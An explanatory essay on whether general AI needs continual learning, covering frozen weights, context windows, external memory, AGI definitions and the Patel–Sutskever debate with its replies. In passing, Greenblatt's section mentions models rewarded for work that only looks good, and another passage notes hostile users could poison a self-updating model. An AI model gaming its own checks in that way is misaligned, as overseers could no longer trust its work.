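# Continual learning and path-dependent reasoning: does general AI need lasting memory?

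## What a language model keeps after training

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience after release. People learn from experience all their lives, but large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly stop learning once they are released. A company trains a model on a very large body of text, freezes the result and sells access to it, and nothing a customer types afterwards changes the model itself.

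People disagree about whether this is a serious defect for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosely defined goal of a machine with the breadth of human ability. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Others reply that long inputs, written notes and periodic retraining are enough. Understanding this dispute requires knowing what remains in a model, or stored alongside it, after a conversation ends.

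### How a frozen model holds a conversation

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences the next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network predicts text well. Further training turns it into a usable assistant. The company then freezes the weights and releases the model.

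In use, the network takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. In symbols, p = f_θ(x), where θ is the weights and x is the text supplied. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of x and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. The weights stay the same throughout. Apart from randomness in picking each token, the output depends only on θ and x.

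The text x has a maximum length, called the context window. Everything the model can take into account at one moment has to fit there: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had a window of roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels according to Transformer.

A chat nevertheless seems continuous because the software resends earlier messages with each new request. Suppose a user asks for dates with the day first, so that 3 April 2026 appears as 03/04/2026, and later asks for a delivery schedule. The model retains nothing between the two requests, but the software sends it the whole transcript, including the instruction about dates, and the schedule comes out in the right format. If the software had deleted that instruction before sending the transcript, the preference would have gone with it.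 If it had changed the instruction to ask for the month first, the model would have followed the altered version. This surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, also gives the model tools, controls what goes into the context window and stores notes.

Resending the transcript with each message makes the network process the same tokens repeatedly. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the transcript is 50,000 tokens long after 100 exchanges, but a network that started from nothing each time would have processed about 2.5 million tokens in all. Providers avoid most of this repetition with a key-value cache. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all large language models, the network computes internal values for every token and uses them when processing later tokens. The cache stores these values so that the network doesn't have to compute them again. Deleting the cache loses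 no information, because the network can rebuild it from the transcript, but rebuilding it takes time.

A system's state is whatever it carries from one moment to the next that can alter its later output. A stateless classifier carries nothing over and maps each input directly to an output, y = f(x), as a simple spam filter does when it classifies each message separately. In a path-dependent reasoner, the output also depends on earlier inputs and their order. Each input x updates the state s to s′ = g(s, x), and input a followed by b may leave a different state from b followed by a. For example, if a user tells a system to write dates "day first" and a week later says "month first, I have moved to Boston", the system should end up writing American dates, but it should not if the same messages arrive in the opposite order.

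Whether a language model is path-dependent depends on what is included in the system. The frozen network alone is a fixed function of the text it receives. Combined with a harness that keeps a growing transcript, it forms a path-dependent system whose state is the transcript. Frozen weights therefore do not imply that a system cannot respond to its history. It is harder to determine what the system retains after the transcript ends.

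### Four places for one fact

The user's date format can be stored in any of four places, which differ a good deal in who controls them and how long they last.

| Where the preference sits | Who writes it | How long it lasts | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The developer, through training | As long as the developer offers that version | Further training, or withdrawal of the model |
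| Context window | The user, by typing it; the harness, by supplying it again | While the text stays in the window | A new session, a cut in the transcript, or a summary that leaves it out |
| External file | The user, the harness, or the model through a command that the harness carries out | Across sessions, with no fixed limit | Deletion or overwriting |
| Later training run | The developer, from records of past use | The life of the new version | Filtering of the records, or later training |

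The released weights hold general facts about dates, such as that most of Europe writes the day first and the United States writes the month first, because the training text contains many examples of both. They hold nothing about this user, who arrived after training had finished, and correcting or praising the model in a chat does not change them. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, describe each released model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training. The weights are kept fixed partly for safety. An article in Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could wear away its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds in the same article that safety tests done before release might no longer hold for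 a model that keeps changing.

A single instruction in the context window can immediately change a model's output. When material in the window improves performance without changing the model's weights, this is called in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020. The improvement disappears when the text that produced it leaves the window. A long session may also require compaction, in which the harness replaces the full record with a shorter summary so that work can continue. A summary such as "the user wants a delivery schedule for April" keeps the task but omits any date format the user specified.

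How much the harness carries over can make a large difference to results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments in which a system receives no instructions and must work out the goal by acting. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% there with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same in both runs, but the harnesses may differ in other ways, so the preserved reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the same release, notes that Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments but lost it after each task, and that nothing accumulated across tasks.

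External memory consists of notes, files and databases that outlast the session. The harness stores a line such as "writes dates day first" in a database and copies it into the context window when the next conversation begins. Claude's apparent memory of a user works this way. According to Transformer, the product keeps chat information in a separate database and consults it as it would an attached document. External memory has no effect until the harness puts its contents back into the window, so a stored preference may not appear in the reply if a search doesn't find it or newer material crowds it out.

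A date format is an easy case for a file because it fits in five words and takes little judgement to apply. Bell and colleagues distinguish between adaptation, or quick adjustment to the situation at hand, and consolidation, which turns past experience into general knowledge that a system can reuse on harder tasks. A file can support adaptation, but it is much less clear whether notes can support consolidation, such as developing an accountant's feel for one client's books.

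The remaining route is a later training run, in which the developer trains the model on records of its use and releases a new version. This training can continue from the existing weights. Bell and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. Continual pre-training keeps a model's general knowledge up to date, and continual fine-tuning specialises it for a task or a user. Transformer therefore overstates the matter when it writes that the model must be retrained on everything it had already learned plus the new material. Full retraining is still common, though, and Bell and colleagues cite estimates that it costs tens of millions of dollars for a model on the scale of GPT-4.5.

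A shared training run is a poor way to teach a model one person's preferred date format. The preference is a tiny part of the training data, and if training did pick it up strongly, the new model would also write day-first dates for customers in Boston. A developer could instead give each user a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook and considers it adequate for small changes but not for large ones.

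Training on new material can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities because changes to its weights overwrite what they held before. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago. How badly it affects today's large models is disputed. Bell and colleagues cite evidence that large pre-trained models are less prone to it, while Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. All existing remedies are partial.

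Test-time training does not fit neatly into the table because it updates some of the model's weights during use. The weights, like the transcript, then record the session. Bell and colleagues warn that the method needs extra computation after release, may fail to capture a user's long-term preferences, and can cause forgetting if developers combine it carelessly with continual adaptation.

### What "needs continual learning" can mean

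In the technical field, continual learning usually refers to changes in the network itself. In the public debate the term is broader and covers lasting improvement from experience after release, wherever the system stores the experience. Some writers say "continuous learning" for the same thing. Weight-based continual learning is the narrower case in which experience after release changes the weights. Because the terms overlap, the sentence "AGI needs continual learning" can express at least three claims:

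- A general AI needs some lasting state, whether in weights, files or anything else.
- A general AI needs weights that change after release.
- A general AI needs to learn as efficiently as a person. The measure here is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt.

A frozen model with a well-kept notes file has lasting state, but its weights don't change. A company that retrained its model every night on millions of conversations would have changing weights, yet the model might learn far less from each example than an apprentice does. A frozen model might also master a new game in a handful of attempts within one context window and keep nothing when the window closes. That would be efficient learning without changing weights or lasting state. Weights that change and stay changed are a form of lasting state, so if a system needs such weights, it also needs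 lasting state. Writers often reason in the other direction, concluding that weights must change from examples in which forgetting is plainly harmful, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

The word "necessary" is just as confusing. Something can be necessary only because the speaker's definition of "AGI" or "learning" includes it, and no experiment can test that kind of claim.

Lasting memory can be necessary in principle, because some questions cannot be answered reliably without it, however large or well trained the system is. For example, the question "Which date format did I ask for last time?" has the same wording for every user, but the right answer depends on the user's history. A stateless classifier returns the same output for the same input, or draws at random from the same set of outputs, so it cannot be reliably right. This does not show that the memory must be stored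 in the weights, since a transcript or a one-line file would be enough.

Lasting memory can also be necessary in practice, for a given job at a given cost. A model that could make perfect use of an unlimited transcript would have everything a user had ever typed. But real context windows are finite, and long ones are expensive. The need also varies by job, since a tool that drafts single letters has much less to retain than one that manages a project for a year. Claims about practical need are the most open to evidence, but also the most likely to go out of date, because a failure that a tester records with one model and harness may not recur with the next.

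### How a definition can settle the matter in advance

Transformer defines learning as "the thing that happens when a model updates its weights". By this definition a frozen model cannot learn, and the article concludes that Claude cannot learn from its mistakes. But a stored note that warns of a past mistake may well prevent another. The definition assumes that learning requires weight updates before any system has been examined.

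A more careful example is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), by 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the researchers take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and give each one 10% of a total score. The theory is a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the ability "to stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". The researchers scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

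| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

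In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% can't be assumed to hold for models released since.

The zeros for storage are largely due to the test conditions. An examiner presents some material, lets the system go through what the paper calls 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences", and then asks about the material in a new session with external tools disabled. The tasks include repeating a phone number, retelling a 3,000-word story and carrying out a procedure by its name. Another task, worth one point in a hundred, is following a user's stylistic preferences without a reminder, which would include the date format. The rule gives internet search as its example of an external tool. If it also covers a notes file, a model with frozen weights and an empty context window must score zero, because it has no access to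 the new material. The zero would then result from the design of the model and the test, and would be weak evidence of how well a complete product works from day to day.

Hendrycks and colleagues are strict because they regard long context windows and database lookups as "capability contortions", workarounds in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. In their view, long contexts are inefficient and expensive to run, and they do not scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They also think retrieval from a database cannot replace an integrated memory of experience. Evidence could overturn these claims about practice, but the scoring follows from the definition. Storage is one of the ten abilities, so a system without it cannot score above 90%, however useful it may be.

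The definition is less decisive on the other two claims. Its wording of the storage ability does not mention weights. The paper suggests that a memory "might take the form of" a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts the weights. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott say only "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates". A strict reading of the ban on tools would nonetheless rule out most alternatives to changing the weights. Sample efficiency is not listed separately among the ten abilities, but the memory tasks test it indirectly. They present the phone number or the story only once, so a system that needed a thousand repetitions would fail them.

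Researchers also disagree about how much the missing ability should count. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all abilities equally, because a system could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions. He doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point, warning that a system with a total of 90% and zero for storage would have a kind of "amnesia". They advise readers to look at the full profile.

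*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same scores using averages in which strengths do not make up for weaknesses. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a single very low score pulls down the result. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, out of 100, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, while the paper's geometric mean is 1.9. The geometric mean reflects the idea of a bottleneck, but it can also hide progress. A plain geometric mean over all ten abilities is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 is better at seven of the ten.

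The definition also affects forecasts, since two people could agree on every technical question and still name different years because they define general AI differently. Khoja and Hiscott call storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They expect that closing it will take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, but not a new paradigm. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model needs more than half of the storage points to score above 95%, so his forecast is partly about continual learning.

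Huxiu lists four definitions of AGI: OpenAI defines it by economic value, François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, by learning efficiency, Google DeepMind by a cognitive profile, and Anthropic by faster research. Sutskever has complained that the term "AGI" overshoots, since a human, who has to learn most things on the job, would not qualify. AGI Society observes that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang named no definition or test when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or nearly had.

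Under Chollet's criterion, general AI must by definition learn efficiently, but the criterion doesn't specify where it must store what it learns. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If the action count is a fair measure, a released model can learn a new environment at least as efficiently as a person without any change to its weights. However, the count leaves out the vast training that came before the first move, and the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike most work. Under an economic definition, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used as a threshold, memory is necessary only if systems without it fail to do the work or do it at a price nobody will pay.

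## The argument of Patel and Sutskever, with the replies to it

Most of the public dispute is about whether an AI that keeps nothing from its work could hold down a job. Patel (2025) started it with an essay on why he expected general AI later than some of his podcast guests did. His evidence was mostly his own experience. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick clips worth posting and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. He was more troubled that, unlike his human editors, the models did not improve with practice.

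### The argument of June 2025

Patel's essay is informal, but its argument can be laid out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A language model improves in this way only within a session, and the improvement disappears when the session ends.
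3. Instructions, notes and summaries cannot carry the skill into the next session, because much of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot easily put it into words.
4. Training a model further after release is no substitute, because someone would have to build a training exercise for every small part of a job.
5. Most white-collar jobs depend on skill that people pick up in this way.
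6. Therefore models can do many of the tasks in a job but cannot fill the job.

Patel thinks a model can learn something useful within a session, and he uses the essay-writing tool as an example. He has a model draft an essay passage by passage, and its suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites a whole paragraph and shows the model his version, its suggestions for the next one are good. By the end of the session the model has some grasp of his style, but it has lost this by the start of the next session.

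That is a fair description of the products of 2025, but the model's grasp of Patel's style came entirely from the rewritten paragraphs in its context window. A harness that saved those paragraphs and supplied them again the next morning would restore that grasp. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about notes. It holds only if the full record of a job grows too long to supply and any shorter text leaves out something important.

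### What notes can carry

Patel supports that premise with an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake, then gives the next beginner written instructions based on what went wrong. No beginner would play Charlie Parker from these instructions, however good they became. He thinks users of language models are in this teacher's position.

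He also reports that after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compacted a long session into a summary, it would often undo an optimization that he and the tool had worked out, because the summary left out the reason for it.

The saxophone is close to a worst case for written instruction because playing it is a bodily skill, while much white-collar work consists of words and numbers. Unlike the next student in the queue, a model can read hundreds of worked examples at once, and a user can test new instructions on it from the same starting state as often as he likes. The compaction failure is closer to real work, but the missing explanation would have fitted in a code comment. It is evidence of a poor summary, whereas the premise requires skills that no summary could hold. However, Patel expected summaries to work better in programming than in most fields, because programming is already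 text, and they failed even there.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputes the same premise in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He finds that language models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory feature has become far better for him. He expected the models of the following 18 months to make this seem magical. He thinks companies need only keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Yet he also says that language models will not continually learn like humans. The two statements are consistent if he expects the same behaviour from a different mechanism, and his comparison with aviation suggests that he does. He writes that engineers are no longer trying to build a bird, but to get from the Wright brothers' aircraft to the Boeing 737.

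Lambert also rejects the aim of replacing workers one for one. He considers today's models to be AGI already, so he doesn't think AGI requires continual learning. For him, the open question is whether the lack of it holds back progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, similarly thinks that models without continual learning could still transform the economy. Both could be right without contradicting Patel's conclusion, because firms might reorganise their work around what models do well while the models remain unable to fill the jobs as they existed before.

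Lambert's evidence about memory, like Patel's, is largely his own impression of a product. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes Lambert's side more cautiously. It argues with fair confidence that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and it sketches a training method that is still untested.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives an argument in principle for the other side. Suppose one system learns by changing its weights over millions of steps, and a developer trains a transformer to imitate it and then freezes the transformer. The transformer would have to reproduce everything the first system goes on to learn, using only the temporary values it computes from its context, which the essay calls impossible. That is plausible for skills that take millions of updates, but a new employee receives perhaps a few thousand corrections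 in six months. We don't know how many internal adjustments a brain makes for each correction, so it is hard to tell which jobs the argument covers.

### A difference of kind or of degree

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the premise about further training in a comment on Patel's essay. This training is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task and receives a score, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Patel objected that his editors had never needed a special exercise for each part of their work. They noticed small things themselves and thought about what his audience liked. A smarter model might be able to turn his general feedback into its own practice problems, but he thought this sounded very hard.

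Greenblatt answered that reinforcement learning could work much more like an editor's experience. His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting accordingly. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. An AI could finish a piece of work, receive or form a judgement of it, and update its weights. Today's systems do this worse than people for two reasons:

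- Their self-verification is less robust. A system has to recognise good work even after training has rewarded it for producing whatever its own judgement approves, including work that only looks good.
- Their sample efficiency is lower, so they learn less from each update. This matters most when outside feedback is rare.

Greenblatt thinks both gaps are matters of degree and that AI systems are improving on each. If so, the gaps might close gradually, without anyone discovering a missing mechanism. But Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, writes that it isn't clear training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He attributes most of the improvement in models to more and better data.

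Learning on the job also takes more than checking one's work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add the new knowledge without overwriting the old. According to Transformer, nobody had demonstrated this as of January 2026.

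Greenblatt also disputes the claim that models can't fill jobs because they can't learn on the job. He thought some other weakness made them fail first at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, models doing software engineering on their own could not match a human given three hours, typically because they acted clumsily or became confused. A human can learn little on the job in three hours, so a lack of such learning can hardly explain the failure. He allowed that it might be the limiting factor in Patel's podcast work, but suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix those tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. The objection weakens as models get better at long tasks, because their remaining failures are then more likely to come from an inability to retain what they learn.

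### The forecasts, and whether automated research would overtake them

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel disagreed and estimated that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave no calculation, and nobody can check the figure directly because progress did not stop.

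He also made two forecasts on which he would bet at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including tracking down receipts, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. The second was that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

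The tax forecast has little to do with continual learning. Patel was cautious there because a model must work for hours before a trainer can grade the result, there is little recorded data of people using computers, and even simple ideas take years to perfect. For example, two years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The 2032 forecast does concern continual learning, and it requires a system to learn as efficiently as a human. A system that permanently retained every correction but needed ten times as many as a human editor would not meet that standard.

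Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that this was his only serious disagreement with Patel. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to surpass the best human programmers around early 2028 and speed up research on algorithms. Once AI did all the research, he thought, progress would accelerate again, and a method that might otherwise have arrived in 2032 would arrive within the same year. In *AI 2027* the transition is gradual. Developers fine-tune a model every week, and later every day, on fresh data that comes increasingly from real work, until a more elegant method replaces this.

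Kokotajlo's reply disputes only how long the gap will last, not the premises about notes and sessions. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, answered this line of argument without naming Kokotajlo. He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had struggled with for most of a century. He added that AI companies were paying to train models to make slides and use spreadsheets, which would be unnecessary if they were close to automating AI research.

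Neither answer is conclusive. People routinely design machines that can do things people cannot, so a system might find a better learning method without having one itself. But research projects depend on learning from months of failed attempts, which may make the task too hard for such a system in practice. A company might train models to use spreadsheets simply because customers will pay for it now.

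Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before AI matches the best people at learning on the job. AI systems can make up for inefficient learning with more data, more computation, and practice environments they build themselves, and many copies can use what one model has learned. He supports this order with a rough calculation. The computation in a human lifetime is perhaps 3 × 10²³ basic arithmetic operations, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, each equal to about 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, with a similar amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. On this view, human learning efficiency is too strict a requirement for general AI, because a system could be transformative well before reaching it.

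### Sutskever's target: a mind that can learn every job

Sutskever reached a position similar to Patel's by a different argument. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he told Patel that two terms had distorted people's thinking. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. "Pre-training", the first and largest stage of training on text, then seemed to deliver generality, because more of it made a model better at almost everything at once. Together they suggested an AI that could do every job on the day of its release. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to acquire it.

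Sutskever would aim instead for something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager and gifted student who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would go through a period of trial and error. Patel suggested that this meant a mind that can learn to do every job rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

This is mainly a proposal about what to build. If general AI means a mind that learns each job after release, then continual learning is necessary by definition, just as memory storage is necessary for a full score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The human example shows that wide competence can grow from modest initial knowledge, but it does not rule out a system that starts with far more knowledge than any person and so has less to learn in each job. Such a system would still start without knowing how a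 particular firm works, which no public text describes. Sutskever did not say whether it would have to store that knowledge in its weights.

### Why he thinks models generalise worse than people

Sutskever also claimed that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considers a more fundamental problem. What they learn from one set of examples carries over less well to others. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program, and it introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model's next fix brings back the first. Yet the same models do very well on hard tests. He suggested that this is because companies take inspiration from published tests when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, and weak generalisation then keeps the gains from spreading to ordinary work.

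Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first.

A system could permanently store every correction it received without generalising from any of them, applying each only to the exact case that prompted it. A video editor who is told that an opening is too slow has to remember the complaint and also recognise the same fault in a different opening. Longer contexts and weight updates would preserve the complaint, but neither guarantees that an AI editor would recognise the fault elsewhere. If Sutskever is right, solving storage alone would leave Patel's AI video editor some way short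 of the 2032 standard.

One objection is that people seem to learn quickly only because evolution has built so much into them. Sutskever largely accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager may learn to drive in ten hours, but their visual system could already recognise cars when they were five. He thinks the explanation fails for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Since people learn these reliably too, he infers that they have a better general method of learning than AI systems do. He said he had ideas about what this method might be but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot assess them. He also allowed that human neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make the method harder to copy. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away.

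The interview also covers how a learner can correct itself without a teacher. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A value function gives an earlier signal by estimating V(s), the final score the learner can expect from its present situation s. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. Similarly, if a model spends a thousand steps on a line of proof and its estimate then drops sharply, it can learn that the line was a poor choice before it has a solution to submit. Sutskever thinks that teenage drivers correct their mistakes this way, and that human emotions may be part of a value function that evolution built in.

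Patel pointed out that, according to the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, such estimates may be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he also said that whatever a learner can do with a value function, it can do without one, "just more slowly". A value function serves much the same purpose as Greenblatt's self-verification, since both let a learner judge its progress without an outside score. Greenblatt sees the other shortfalls as matters of degree, whereas Sutskever suspects that a principle of learning remains undiscovered.

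Their disagreement predates GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3. Those counts are evidence against a large human advantage in learning new puzzles within a session. But Sutskever's examples concern messier work, where success at one task should improve judgement at another, and action counts don't measure that improvement.

### Patel's later versions

AI companies were paying suppliers to build environments in which AI models learned to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. By December 2025 Patel was arguing that this effort was pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job, and that if they weren't, general AI was not close. He considered the objection that it's cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underrated how much of a job is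 specific to one company.

Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel did not dispute this, but argued that it is not worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and then another for that laboratory's next small task. The premise that further training is no substitute therefore depends on such training being too expensive, and cheaper or automated fine-tuning could overturn it.

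In the same essay, Patel did not consider continual learning sufficient for AGI, which he defined as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected significant progress on it by 2030, but thought other obstacles would remain. He thought companies would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

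In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel began with the case against his own view. Models learn with perhaps a millionth of a person's sample efficiency during training, but a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. People say a new employee takes six months to become productive. If the context window could hold those six months of experience, the model's weights might never need to change.

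Whether they could fit depends on the job. If an office worker reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, six months would come to about 7 million tokens, a few times the largest windows that Transformer reported in January 2026. Video takes around a million tokens an hour by Patel's figure, so the thousand or so working hours in six months would come to a billion tokens if the AI had to watch all of them. On these assumptions, a copy editor's experience might soon fit, but Patel's AI video editor would need either a window hundreds of times larger than the largest reported or a good way of selecting footage.

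One of Patel's three answers to the case against him concerns tasks that nobody can repeat. Reinforcement learning has worked best in areas such as programming, where a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same problem from the same starting point. He suspects that models have been slower to learn to operate websites partly because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, but they cannot rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company. The result may take years to arrive, and no one can go back and change one decision at a time to see which mattered. A model therefore has to learn such work from little experience. Patel calls it an open question whether training on repeatable tasks will produce a model that can do this within its context window. If it does, the model could handle an unrepeatable task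 without any change to its weights, so this answer concerns how efficiently a model learns and leaves open where the learning is stored.

His second answer is that AI companies waste what their models encounter in use. He estimates that 30–50% of a company's computation goes to running models for customers, and says this does almost nothing to improve them. Yet a model only encounters the real workings of organisations, and the mistakes it tends to make there, when it is in use. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. This is a strong reason for companies to train on records of use, but they could also do that through periodic retraining, and the data could be valuable without being necessary.

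Patel's third answer concerns compression. The key-value cache grows with every token, and by his arithmetic it uses tens of millions of times as much storage per token as training leaves in the weights. He argues that people reduce their experience to intuitions and general knowledge rather than retaining it word for word, and he thinks this reduction itself helps them to generalise. This answer bears most directly on the weights of the three, but it shows only that some compression is needed. Patel also mentions methods that shrink the cache or read it selectively, and he doubts that the design of the network is the main obstacle.

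Patel's use of the term "continual learning" changed between his two essays. In June 2025 it covered any way a model might improve with experience as a human does, and he offered "test time training" as another name for it. In June 2026 he defined it as updating a model's weights from its use. A frozen model that learned a job perfectly from a six-month context would count as continual learning in the first sense but not the second, so comparing his forecasts requires checking which meaning applies. In August 2026, Patel wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AIs could not perform "whole jobs as competently as humans" if they had to rely on text files between sessions.

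### Getting a session back into the weights

Patel acknowledges that moving experience into the weights is difficult because models learn much less efficiently from weight updates than from text in their context. So products that keep updating a model in use have relied on a great many users to teach it the same thing. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which suggestions they will accept. One employee's week provides far less data, and much of what it teaches applies only to one firm. Patel therefore regards sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected problems.

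One method he discusses is on-policy self-distillation. It starts with two copies of a model. The teacher has the text c that accumulated during a long session, and the student does not. Both receive a task x, and the student writes an answer y. At each token the method compares two probabilities:

- the student's, p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)
- the teacher's, p(y_t | c, x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token in question and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as though it had been through the session, and the session's text is no longer needed.

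Patel sees several advantages in this method. Nobody has to score the answer, and the student gets a signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it one score for the whole attempt. The method also avoids training the model to recite the session, as training directly on the transcript would. Patel says people do not get better at a job by remembering every day of it word for word. One weakness is that when the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its answer follows a path the teacher would not have taken, so the teacher's guidance there is less useful. Patel thinks the teacher could fix this by rewriting the answer from the mistake onward. The method also depends on in-context learning, because the student can learn only what the teacher learned from the session.

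His more speculative proposal is "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of the work it had met, practise there and update its weights. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program, and writes that it would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. However, the program plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one, so it needs less real experience but more computation. An office is also much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a model that practised on a faulty simulation of a client might learn behaviour that doesn't work with the real client.

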